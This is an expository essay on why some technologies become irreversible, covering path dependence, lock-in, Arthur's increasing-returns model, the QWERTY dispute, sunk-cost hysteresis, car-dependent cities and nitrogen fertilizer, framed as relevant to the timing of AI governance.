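# Why technologies that reshape their surroundings become irreversible, and what this implies for the timing of AI governance

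## What makes a technology irreversible

Some technologies change their surroundings so thoroughly that people cannot easily return to how they lived before. Economists and historians have studied such cases for decades, mostly under the names path dependence and lock-in. Researchers in AI governance, who study the laws, standards and company rules that steer artificial intelligence, have taken up the subject because it affects when those rules should be made. If AI is such a technology, some goals may be achievable only if the rules are made early.

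Electricity is the clearest example of an irreversible technology. Roughly a billion people lived without it in 1800, but more than eight billion are alive today, and taking it away would very likely kill a great many of them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, expect a catastrophic loss of life from the disruption of services such as healthcare and international trade. The effect on food would matter at least as much. Most people in earlier agricultural societies had to work at growing food, until machinery, artificial fertilizer and pesticides let a shrinking share of the population feed a much larger whole. Industry produces all of these inputs, and almost all industrial production relies on electricity, as Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Place to Hide*. The arrangements that kept people alive in 1800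 are gone, and a far larger population now depends on what replaced them.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models how a worldwide failure of the electrical grid would affect wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, which together supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. In the first year, with farmers rationing their stored fertilizer, pesticide and fuel, yields fell by 15 to 37 percent depending on the crop. Once those stores ran out, yields fell by 35 to 48 percent, and by as much as 75 percent in the worst-hit regions. The model probably understates the loss because it leaves out improved crop varieties, for which no good global data exist. But a good deal of maize and soy now feeds animals and could feed people instead. The model also assumes that the grid fails suddenly. A society that gave up electricity over several generations would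 face different and presumably smaller losses, so the harm from abandoning a technology depends partly on how quickly it happens.

Real blackouts give more direct evidence, on a far smaller scale. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths within two days than expected on ordinary days, with a credible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear excess in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days sooner than they otherwise would have. The effect is clearer among nursing-home residents in Florida after Hurricane Irma. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* estimates that the odds of death within seven days were about 25 percent higher for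 those who lost power. In a blackout, medical devices stop, ambulances come late, and people poison themselves by running generators indoors. These outages ended because repair crews could rely on a working economy, which they could not do if electricity were lost permanently.

### The argument in premises

The same structure may recur with other technologies, AI among them. Written out, it runs as follows.

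1. People adopt a technology widely.
2. Their surroundings, the people themselves and their rivals adjust to it. Engineers build networks and cities around it, users let older skills go, and competitors who hold out fall behind.
3. These adjustments raise the cost of going back, or of crossing over to an alternative that people passed up.
4. Some futures that were once open drop out of reach.
5. So decisions taken before the adjustment count for more than decisions taken after it.

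The first four are empirical claims, and any of them can be false for a given technology. For example, people may adopt a device without changing anything around it, and they would then lose little more than the device by giving it up.

*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, by the economic historian Paul David (2000), gives a small example of the whole sequence. Before 2000, organisations had to repair software that stored years as two digits and could malfunction when the century turned. Data formats that nobody had adopted might have been easy to modify, but people's records were already stored in the existing ones. David suggests that part of the money spent on such repairs is the deferred cost of earlier, hasty decisions.

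Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a different early decision would have led to a different outcome. To see why, we need to separate several ideas that people tend to confuse when they call a technology irreversible.

### Path dependence, lock-in and practical irreversibility

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, so that a different early history would have led to a different outcome. David's formal definition covers processes with an element of chance, which are path dependent when the long-run probabilities of their outcomes depend on their history. In an ergodic process, by contrast, early events eventually stop affecting the outcome. For example, milk stirred into coffee ends up evenly spread wherever it was poured in.

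Lock-in is a state that a path-dependent process is very unlikely to leave, because leaving is too costly or because nobody who could change it will do so. David uses the word much like W. Brian Arthur, the economist who modelled how a small early lead among rival technologies can grow. Both call a system locked in once it has entered a region where it keeps returning to the same resting point unless an outside force moves it. In the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, a typist might gladly use another layout if every manufacturer and employer changed too, but gains little by changing alone. The resting point may be the best available, no worse than the others, or one that everyone regrets having reached.

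Two critics of the idea, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, consider lock-in serious only when everyone would gain by switching, even after accounting for all the switching costs. They expect such cases to be rare. David agrees, since sensible people would already have switched, but he objects that the earlier choice may itself have created the switching costs, and that someone deciding at the start could have avoided them. His approach is better for deciding when to act, because an adviser at the start cares about all the costs a choice will create, including those that will later make it seem reasonable not to switch.

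Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. They build on Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013), from which they take three marks of an irreversible change: its effects last a long time, nobody can undo it except perhaps at enormous cost, and what it creates, damages or destroys is irreplaceable. Verbruggen treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility proper at the far end. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a weaker test because it is very hard to be sure that any change is at the far end. Whether a change meets their test can vary over time, and they allow that the most powerful AI systems might one day reverse trends that people had thought practically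 irreversible.

A technology can become irreversible in more than one way. People came to depend on electricity once they had built their lives around it. Nuclear weapons changed what states had reason to do. Even if governments dismantled every warhead, they would still have reason to plan around the fact that others know how to make them. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, draws on the history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States. He considers a technology reversible if people can stop its further development and spread and can also undo its unwanted results. A government that closes its reactors may meet the first condition but not the second, because it must still look after radioactive waste for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle.

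The weak point in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition is the word "motivated", which could describe actual or hypothetical groups. If it describes actual groups, every innovation that nobody wants to undo counts as irreversible, because there is no motivated group to reverse it. That can't be what they mean. If it describes hypothetical groups, the question is whether people could undo the change if they wanted to. A change that a determined government could reverse within a year then counts as reversible, even if no government will ever want to reverse it. Yet that change may last as long as one that nobody can undo.

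Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) makes the same objection to definitions of lock-in that require escape to be impossible. People with power may keep shaping a society in a certain way indefinitely, even though they could change course, and the essay treats such cases as central to what "lock-in" should cover. (It prefers a definition based on how far uncertainty about the long run has shrunk, written for artificial general intelligence, AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.) Because of such cases, the definition of lock-in above has two parts, one about cost and one about will, while practical irreversibility covers only what people are able to do.

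A change that nobody wants to undo often needs no remedy. Few people with electric light want to go back to candles. But the people with the power to reverse a change may be content with it while others are not. Premise 2 also applies to preferences as well as to infrastructure. People who have grown up with a technology may have acquired some of their preferences from it, so their contentment is weaker evidence than it seems that the original choice was a good one.

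### Why early choices also need contingency

David makes the missing assumption precise with the term "absorbing state", meaning a state that a process never leaves once it has entered it. If a process has only one absorbing state and will sooner or later reach it, the outcome is irreversible and, in David's word, "pre-destined", but it is not path dependent. A process is path dependent when it has two or more absorbing states and the course of events determines which one it ends in.

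An illustration with invented numbers shows how much turns on this. Suppose that in each year a society has a 20 percent chance of adopting some technology for good. It will adopt the technology eventually, after five years on average. A law that halves the yearly chance to 10 percent doubles the average wait to ten years and leaves the destination exactly where it was. Now suppose that the technology comes in two versions, A and B, and that each has a 10 percent yearly chance of taking over for good. The probability of ending with A is

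0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 1/2.

A law that halves A's yearly chance lowers this to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3.

The same law does nothing if it is passed after A has taken over. The early law is therefore more useful than the late one in both cases, but it changes where the society ends up only in the second. In the first it delays the outcome, which may still be worthwhile if people use the years to prepare.

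A choice can also be open but easy to reverse. A city that picks one ticketing system for its buses might easily have picked another, but if it can switch cheaply next year, it has little reason to agonise now. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, a report from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, distinguishes persistence (how long a feature of the world lasts) from contingency (how things would have turned out otherwise). The argument for early governance requires a technology's effects to be both persistent and contingent.

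Of the two properties, contingency is much harder to establish. Electricity is clearly still in use, but nobody can rerun history to see whether an industrial world could have done without it, and David himself concedes that judging how much path dependence matters economically involves difficult counterfactuals. The answer for electricity is probably no, because it is hard to picture an industrial society that knew how to generate it and never adopted it. Electricity is the standard example of an irreversible technology, but it is therefore a poor example of one that an early decision could have averted. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer an AI case that may have both properties. They write that cheap mass surveillance could irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, but that whether this happens depends more on politics than on the technology.

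### Function, design and supplier

Much confusion about irreversibility comes from not specifying what has become fixed. Verbruggen observes that whether one thing can substitute for another depends on how much weight people give to strict identity versus functional performance. Replacing an old bulb with a new kind is no loss to someone who wants a lit room, but it is a loss to someone who values the old bulb for itself.

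This suggests that a change can become irreversible at three levels. The function is the job that people have come to rely on, such as lighting or the food supply. The design is the particular way of doing that job, such as one type of reactor or one keyboard layout. The supplier is whoever provides it.

A technology that is locked in at one level is often free to change at another. Americans kept using the telephone after AT&T, which had dominated the country's telephone service and looked immovable for decades, broke up in 1984. According to David, microwave transmission had begun in the 1950s to undermine the rules that protected AT&T's dominance, and the break-up then opened the way to a different market. The QWERTY design, which its inventors patented in 1878 for typewriters, has outlived the typewriter and is now used on machines that other companies make for other purposes.

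The levels probably also differ in how easily they could have turned out otherwise. Once offices wanted typing machines, some layout was going to become standard, but for a time it could have been any of several. If this holds more widely, early decisions can influence the design and the supplier more than the function. Each level also needs its own evidence. Evidence that hospitals can no longer manage without software that reads scans would show that they depend on the function, but not whether they could change to a different kind of model or buy from a different company.

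## How an early lead among rival technologies becomes permanent

Early decisions can steer a design only while its rivals are still competing with it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur built a model of how that competition ends, which he later published in a journal as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The model is simple enough to work through by hand.

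### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People choose between them one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Nobody can wait, and nobody switches afterwards. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and an observer cannot predict the order in which they choose. Each person picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment.

A technology's value to an adopter has a fixed part, which reflects taste or circumstances, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already adopted it. The second part can grow through experience, as it did for supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once engineers could learn from ones that were flying. It can also grow through compatibility. As the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains, a railway gains more from a track gauge if more of the lines it connects to use the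 same gauge. Economists say that technologies whose value grows with adoption have increasing returns.

Suppose that a B-lover starts out valuing B by an amount g more than A, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds r to its value. If n_A people have chosen A and n_B people have chosen B, the B-lover will pick A when

r × n_A > g + r × n_B, or in other words n_A − n_B > g / r.

So only the size of A's lead matters. Once it exceeds g / r, even B-lovers choose A. That widens the lead, so every later adopter chooses A too. Likewise, if B gets far enough ahead, every later adopter chooses B.

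Suppose, for example, that A-lovers value A at 10 and B at 8, that B-lovers do the reverse, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to that technology's value. The threshold is then a lead of 2 / 0.1 = 20 adopters. If 60 people have chosen A and 35 have chosen B, a B-lover gets 8 + 6 = 14 from A and only 10 + 3.5 = 13.5 from B, and so chooses A.

Before either side reaches the threshold, A's lead rises by one whenever an A-lover arrives and falls by one whenever a B-lover does, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. We can work out how long this lasts from the square of the lead. A lead of d becomes either d + 1 or d − 1, and the squares of these average d² + 1, so the squared lead grows by one per adoption on average. A lead of 20 in either direction has a square of 400, so it takes 400 adoptions on average to reach it (and 441 to pass it).

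The next table tracks A's growing lead, assuming that an indifferent adopter sticks with their favourite. The last column gives the subsidy needed to persuade the next B-lover to choose B.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 10 | 74% | none |
| 20 | 98% | none |
| 120 | 100% | 10 |
| 1,020 | 100% | 100 |

The subsidy keeps rising because everyone now chooses A, and each new user adds 0.1 to its advantage. Paying 100 per person would persuade only the B-lovers to choose B. A-lovers would still choose A, so its lead would on average stay the same. To shrink the lead, the government would also have to pay A-lovers, starting at 104 each. On these numbers, getting B to take over the market costs about 10 units in total when the two technologies are level, because the government need only pay a few A-lovers 2 or less each. Once A is 1,020 users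 ahead, it costs about 52,000.

This is a strong argument for acting early, but it depends on the government knowing that B is the better choice. Arthur recommends tilting the market at the outset when a government clearly favours one outcome. He adds that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to determine, and that exploring many unknown paths also has costs.

How long the outcome stays easy to change depends on the ratio g / r. If each adopter added only 0.01, the threshold would be 200 and the average wait would be 40,000 adoptions. Feedback that is ten times weaker therefore keeps the choice open for a hundred times as many adoptions. To estimate how long they have to decide, people need to know how strongly tastes differ, how much each new user helps the next, and how fast adoption is happening.

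### When the market does not tip, and when it tips the wrong way

Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once builders have used the best dam sites. Adopters then turn to whichever technology has fallen behind, so early events have no lasting effect, and in Arthur's model the two competing technologies end up with equal shares. Differences between users can also keep rival technologies in use. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different grades.

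Lock-in can also fail to happen if additional adopters stop making a technology more valuable. Suppose that in the example above only the first 15 adopters of each technology add to its value. A's bonus then never exceeds 1.5, which is less than the 2 by which B-lovers prefer B, so they never switch. A technology that improves with use therefore locks in only if the improvement continues long enough to outweigh the differences in what people want.

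When a market tips, it may tip towards the worse technology. Suppose A-lovers value A at 12 instead of 10. A is then the better choice for the population, judged by the sum of everyone's payoffs. B needs a lead of about 40 to win over the A-lovers, while A needs a lead of only about 20 to win over the B-lovers, so A wins about two times in three. The rest of the time, B takes the market because of who happened to arrive first.

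The technology that is worth less in the long run can win even without bad luck. Suppose that everyone has the same tastes and initially values A at 10 and B at 8, but that each adoption of A raises its value by 0.1 and each adoption of B raises its value by 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. Yet after more than ten adoptions, B would have been worth more than A is after the same number. Because everyone has the same tastes, the order of arrival makes no difference, and an observer could have predicted the result. But subsidies totalling 7.7 to the first seven adopters of B would have been enough to change it.

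Arthur's simplifications can make lock-in look weaker or stronger than it is. He leaves out expectations, although he notes in the abstract of his 1989 article that they can make lock-in worse even when they are rational, presumably because people join the technology they expect to win. He also leaves out the buildings and networks that people construct around a technology, which make leaving it even more expensive. But he assumes that nobody owns either technology. In a real market, an owner who was confident in B could sell it at a loss until it caught up.

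Arthur's historical examples are suggestive but not conclusive. Steam, electric and gasoline engines competed to power the early car, and he dates gasoline's decisive lead to between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better than the steam cars. He cites later engineering studies to suggest that a fully developed steam car might have been as good or better, but he advises caution about such claims. He also admits that his models don't exactly fit the most common real case, in which people adopt a technology because it suits their conditions, but by the time those conditions change, everything else has adapted to it. He wrote that it remained to be shown whether his results applied to the actual economy.

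### The dispute over the keyboard

The typewriter keyboard became the standard test case. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes built a machine whose typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, tended to jam when struck in quick succession. Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jamming, and mechanics at the gun maker Remington completed the layout after the company took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 of these typewriters. Rivals soon offered machines without typebars, and some came with a keyboard called the "Ideal", whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

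QWERTY won in the 1890s, even though better engineering was removing the original reason for it. David attributes this to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and which typists learned on Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. He identifies three conditions that locked the layout in. First, a typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine. Second, the whole system became cheaper to use as more people settled on one layout, because employers could more easily find typists and typists could more easily find work. Third, retraining a typist was expensive, while rebuilding a machine was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

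The history fits Arthur's assumptions quite well, including that nobody owned the competing designs. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, point out that the 1878 patent shows the QWERTY layout in a drawing but claims only the machine's mechanical parts. The layout soon passed into the public domain.

David went further and concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a rival layout that August Dvorak and a colleague developed in the 1930s. He reports that in US Navy experiments during the 1940s, typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

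Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. The Navy study is a particularly poor source because Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, conducted it and wrote the report himself, according to a later account cited by Galbraith and Kay. He also stood to earn licence fees if people adopted his keyboard. When the federal government considered switching in the 1950s, the General Services Administration published a new test with 20 typists. Those using Dvorak's keyboard were less accurate in both one-minute and five-minute tests, and the lead researcher advised against the change. That sample was also small, however, and Galbraith and Kay cite other work that estimates typing speed from finger movements and gives Dvorak's layout a slight advantage.

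The Navy's figure, if it were true, would also weaken David's argument. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large employer could have profited from it without waiting for anyone else to switch. The economist Deirdre McCloskey made much the same point when she asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls her test circular because she assumes that markets correct their own mistakes. His objection is sound where each firm's gain depends on what other firms do. But a company with 3,000 typists could capture much of the gain by itself, so its failure to switch is some evidence that the gain is small. In 1985 David had suggested that employers would not pay to teach skills that workers could take elsewhere. But while most offices used QWERTY, typists trained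 on Dvorak's keyboard had few other places to use that skill.

None of this makes QWERTY the best layout. Galbraith and Kay argue that it is still very efficient because it lets typists alternate between hands, but their comparison with modern layouts uses only the ten most common pairs of letters and the five most common triplets. Their evidence about the original machine is better. A typist copying Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, would have struck two neighbouring typebars in succession only 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. QWERTY was therefore a very good solution to the problem that Sholes faced.

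David calls a choice an accident when whoever made it gave little weight to the consequences that later turned out to matter. QWERTY fits this definition because Sholes wanted to stop typebars from jamming, and people now use his layout on devices that have no typebars. Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was no accident of history, but David doesn't mean that the choice was random or foolish.

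There is good evidence that the QWERTY layout outlived its original purpose, but little evidence that people lose much by keeping it. It is harder to say whether another layout could have won. Galbraith and Kay mention that a typewriter sold in France had a QWERTY keyboard in 1901 and the AZERTY layout by 1911, and AZERTY is still standard there. This suggests that more than one layout can last once a country has settled on it. But AZERTY differs from QWERTY in only a few keys, and French uses letters in different proportions, so this is weak evidence that a radically different keyboard could have taken over.

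### What counts as serious path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the broader theory. In 1995 they divided path dependence into three degrees, which David summarises in his reply. In first-degree cases, the possible outcomes are equally good. Arthur's example of drivers on an island, who must all drive on the same side of the road, belongs here if neither side is better. In second-degree cases, people make the best choice they can with what they know, but later discover a better alternative. In third-degree cases, which are rare and the ones Liebowitz and Margolis consider serious, everyone would gain from a switch even after paying for it.

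David objects both that earlier choices create the switching costs and that the three degrees measure how good an outcome is, not whether history determined it. He also observes that the reasons a market went wrong may differ from the reasons it stays wrong. In the 1880s, nobody could have reached an agreement with the millions of people who would later learn to type. An agreement among all of today's typists is possible but would be extremely expensive to organise. A government may be able to correct what private firms cannot, although doing so may cost more than it is worth.

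The most important cases for the timing of governance are probably those in which people choose sensibly and later regret it. Liebowitz and Margolis see no market failure there, since nobody could have done better with the knowledge available. But people might have obtained more knowledge before committing. David suggests that governments delay irreversible commitments and improve the information on which others will choose, and he denies that path dependence calls for governments to pick winners. The early subsidy in Arthur's model, by contrast, works best for a government that has already decided which technology it wants.

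The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. The sceptics want defenders of path dependence to show that the losses are large. David replies that the sceptics have never shown them to be small, and that proving either would require simulating a history that never happened. He proposes a more modest standard. To show path dependence, a historian must find a moment when several courses were feasible, each of which would have lasted once taken, and must show that whatever selected one of them was not aimed at the consequences that now interest us. To show that the market also failed, the historian must also show that increasing returns prevented prices from guiding people to the better course.

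The keyboard plausibly meets the first standard, but the evidence that it meets the second is weak. David also accepts that keyboards and railway gauges have stayed fixed for an unusually long time. He writes that most established arrangements face disruption more often, including from politics and culture. His best-known example may therefore make lock-in seem longer-lasting than it usually is.

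### Testing lock-in in the laboratory

Unlike historical cases, a small experimental market can be run many times. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up competition between two platforms, one better by design, and controlled how much of a head start the worse one got. Their own summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), reports that subjects never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty rounds of competition, even when it had a substantial head start. Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), presented this as evidence that the market always goes to the superior platform.

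"Always" is too strong even for this experiment, because no failures in sixty rounds would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent, assuming the rounds were independent. A more serious problem emerged when Heggedal and Helland (2012) changed the payoffs. In *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, they first obtained the same result, with subjects almost always moving to the better platform even if the worse one had started with a monopoly. They then raised the payoffs for combinations of choices that no group would settle on, and subjects no longer moved reliably to the better platform. The change did not affect which platform paid best, which was safer, or the minimum payoff players could guarantee themselves.

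The experiments show that a head start need not be decisive, and that whether people escape it can depend on details that look unimportant. They don't establish how often real markets resemble the version in which people escaped. Early adopters of a new technology, unlike an experimenter, often can't tell which option is worse, and a laboratory session can't reproduce years of training on one layout. The results are most useful as evidence against the idea that increasing returns alone are enough to trap people with an inferior product.

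### What would have appeared anyway

Early choices can also influence what inventors work on. In one variation Arthur considers, adopting a technology doesn't improve it directly but raises the chance that someone will discover an improvement. A technology that nobody uses may then look worse than it is because nobody has worked on it.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter on innovation research, imagines restarting history soon after humans evolved and asks whether the steam engine, the computer and the internet would appear again. He first argues that much would be different. Inventors often combine existing components, and they have searched only part of the enormous number of possible combinations, rather haphazardly. A few of the ideas they find gain an early lead, often for highly contingent reasons, and continue to benefit from it.

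Clancy then gives reasons to expect limits. Most of the possible combinations may be useless, which would leave inventors with far fewer real alternatives. The regularities of nature are the same for everyone, and people could probably discover them by many routes. Human inventors can also survey the possibilities, which biological evolution cannot do. He concludes that a different history would probably change the timing, sequence and details of technologies a great deal, but that the major technological paradigms would tend to appear eventually. This judgement draws on several fields of research, and nobody can test it directly, but it is consistent with the keyboard's history. Sholes was, by David's count, the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter, so the machine would very likely have appeared without him, though its keyboard layout might not have.

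If Clancy is right, an early rule about AI is more likely to affect when capable systems arrive and how they work than whether anyone ever builds them. Differences that are "details" in a history of all human technology can matter a great deal to the people who live with them. Arthur suggests, for example, that a well-timed lobbying campaign or the opening of a new industrial region could lead a country to move most of its freight by road instead of rail. Both roads and railways would exist either way, but the country's towns, air and public finances could be quite different.

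## How rebuilding cities, farms and power systems rules out going back

A country's choice between road and rail freight also depends on what it has already built. A road or a power plant costs a great deal to build and much less to keep using, and its owner can't recover the construction cost by closing it. This alone can make a decision hard to reverse, even if the technology has no increasing returns.

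### Why a plant keeps running at a price too low to justify building it

Suppose a hypothetical plant costs 40 to build and 10 a year to run, and money earns 5 percent interest. Tying up 40 in the plant costs 2 a year in lost interest, so the plant is worth building only if a year's output sells for more than 12. Once the plant exists, the 40 is a sunk cost, meaning that the owner can't get it back. If a year's output then sells for 11, the owner regrets having built the plant but still earns 1 a year more than by closing it, and so keeps it running until the price falls to 10. If closing costs another 20 for demolition and cleanup, each year of delay saves 1 in interest, so the owner will accept a loss of up to 1 a year and keep the plant running until the price falls to 9.

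So when the price is 11, we need to know past prices to tell whether a plant exists. If the price has always been 11, nobody has built one. If it once rose to 13 and investors expected it to stay there, somebody probably did, and that plant is still running now that the price has fallen back. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning an effect that remains after its cause has gone.

The gap matters for the timing of policy. Suppose the price is 13 and a government wants to do without the plant. Before construction, a tax of slightly more than 1 a year is enough to discourage investors. Afterwards, the tax has to exceed 3, or 4 if closing costs 20. Closing the plant may not even make sense. If its pollution does 2 a year of damage, its output is worth 11 after subtracting the damage, which is too little to justify building it but enough to justify running it. A government that acts late may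 therefore be right to tolerate a plant it should have prevented. Liebowitz and Margolis would not count this kind of case as a failure, but David thought an adviser at the start should care about it.

So far we have assumed that the owner expects today's price to last. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) that the gap is wider if the price moves unpredictably. An investor facing a price of 12.5 may prefer to wait, because the price could fall and leave them stuck with the plant. An owner facing a price of 9.5 may prefer to keep the plant, because the price could recover and rebuilding would cost another 40. The next table applies Dixit's model to the same plant, assuming that the price has no upward or downward trend.

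| Typical change in price over a year | Build above | Close below | Build above (closing costs 20) | Close below (closing costs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| 10% | 15.5 | 7.8 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 18.7 | 6.7 | 19.7 | 5.8 |

With price changes of 10 percent a year, the gap between the two thresholds grows from 2 to almost 8. Uncertainty makes people slower both to adopt a technology and to abandon it. A closing cost also makes investors slightly more cautious, because they may have to pay it one day.

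How far the result generalises depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds, across a broader class of models, that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but that the effect of greater volatility can depend on the process behind it. Longer-lasting shocks also make well-entrenched firms more likely to leave, presumably because these firms have less reason to wait for a recovery.

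A more basic limit is that equipment wears out. If the plant lasts 40 years and the price is still 11 at the end, nobody will replace it. Sunk costs can therefore delay an exit by decades, but a technology becomes permanent only if something else makes each replacement worth buying.

### Cars and the cities built around them

In a city where most people walk, homes, shops and workplaces have to be close together. Cars let people live on cheaper land farther out. Builders then put houses on larger plots and surround shops with parking, so the distances grow until walking is no longer practical.

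Public transport also suffers when people live further apart. Suppose people will walk up to 800 metres to a bus stop, so each stop serves about 2 square kilometres. Suppose also that 2 percent of the residents in that area board there on a given day, and that a bus is worth running if it picks up five passengers at each stop. With 10,000 residents per square kilometre, 400 people use the stop, enough for 80 buses a day, or one every 13 minutes over a 17-hour day. With 1,500 residents per square kilometre, only 60 people use it, enough for one bus every 85 minutes. Hardly anyone who can drive will wait that long, so the share of residents who ride falls below 2 percent and the company has to cut the service again.

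The social critic Ivan Illich called the result a "radical monopoly" in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). Cars have a radical monopoly if people can't get around without them, even if many companies make them, whereas an ordinary monopoly means that only one company sells them. Illich's examples included Los Angeles, where he thought cars had practically ruled out travel on foot or by bicycle. Of the three levels at which a technology can become fixed, a radical monopoly is at the level of the design. Breaking up a large carmaker would change the supplier, but it wouldn't help someone who can't drive to reach a shop ten kilometres away.

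A radical monopoly can leave people worse off than if the technology had never arrived, including people who never adopted it. Suppose everyone in a walkable city starts with a standard of living of 10, and the first person to buy a car gets 12. After the city has spread out, drivers get 9 and everyone else gets 4. Each resident is now better off with a car than without one, but all of them were better off before the city changed. So the fact that nearly everyone drives is weak evidence that they would have chosen this city over the old one. The numbers are invented, though, so they aren't evidence about real cities. Many people wanted the larger houses and gardens that cars made it possible for them to have, and if drivers in the rebuilt city get 14 instead of 9, most residents have gained.

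Unlike a single plant, a city never has to replace everything at once. A car may last fifteen years, a house several times as long, and the route of a road longer still. Anyone replacing one part has to fit it to the parts that remain. A commuter whose car breaks down buys another because the houses are still far apart, and a developer who replaces an old building adds parking because the customers still drive. Each replacement is a new investment in the existing layout. If owners replaced 1 percent of a city's buildings each year, about 60 percent of the old ones would still be standing after fifty years. A determined city government could reverse the pattern, so it isn't practically irreversible, but the work would have to continue under many later governments.

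Los Angeles is also good evidence of how long an old transport system can affect a city. By the 1910s it had one of the largest urban rail networks in the world. Brooks and Lutz explain in *Why Millions of Angelenos Live According to the Plan* that a new streetcar line made downtown easier to reach from the land around it, which raised the land's value. The companies built no new lines after 1922, and the last streetcars stopped running in 1963. Yet two boulevards that Brooks and Lutz describe still follow the pattern typical of streetcar routes, with businesses along the main streets, apartment buildings in the surrounding blocks, and single-family houses slightly farther away.

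*Vestiges of Transit* (2019) finds that the influence of the streetcars is still readily visible in where people live most densely, and that it has not faded in the roughly sixty years since the system closed. Brooks and Lutz examine land-use regulation both as a consequence of the streetcars and as a reason their effect persists. One possible mechanism is that planners writing rules for a district with apartment buildings are likely to permit them, and the rules then determine what owners can build when the old buildings come down.

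The finding needs some care, because streetcar companies had good reason to build where they expected people to settle, and some of those places might have become dense anyway. But if the effect is real, it suggests that rebuilding a city around a technology is not enough to keep that technology in use, since streetcars shaped Los Angeles and the city still gave them up. How hard a technology is to replace depends on whether the surroundings it creates also suit its rivals. Cars could use streets laid out for streetcars, but a streetcar line can't easily serve houses spread thinly over a wide area.

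### Nitrogen fertilizer and the people it feeds

Plants need nitrogen, but they can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent for a method of combining nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, which farmers can use as fertilizer and factories can turn into other fertilizers. Carl Bosch developed the method on an industrial scale. Before that, industry relied on limited sources of nitrogen such as Peruvian guano and Chilean saltpetre.

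Erisman and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimate that the average hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, mainly because of the Haber–Bosch process. They calculate that nitrogen from the process fed 44 percent of the world's population in 2000 and 48 percent in 2008, which would be more than three billion people. Carnegie Science's *Toward net zero emissions nitrogen fertilizers* gives a newer estimate by Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli as nearly four billion, and Our World in Data gives it as about 3.8 billion in 2019. Our World in Data assumes that the share has stayed at 48 percent since 2008, which would make the number now about 3.9 billion in a world of 8.2 billion.

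Each of these numbers depends on a guess about how productive farming would have become without synthetic nitrogen. Erisman and colleagues assume that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000. As a rough calculation, raising 1.9 people per hectare by 20 percent gives 2.28, which is 47 percent below 4.3 and close to their published share. If productivity had instead risen by 50 percent without synthetic nitrogen, farmers would be feeding 2.85 people per hectare. The shortfall would then be 34 percent, which is still about 2.8 billion people today.

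Fertilizer differs from a power plant because a population has grown to depend on it. A plant's owner can decide not to replace the plant, but no decent government could make that decision about people. Farmers who went back to feeding 2.28 people per hectare, the figure in this calculation, would need almost twice as much arable land to produce the same food. Synthetic nitrogen therefore meets the definition of practical irreversibility about as clearly as any technology does, at least for several generations. A much smaller population could need much less of it, but population usually changes slowly.

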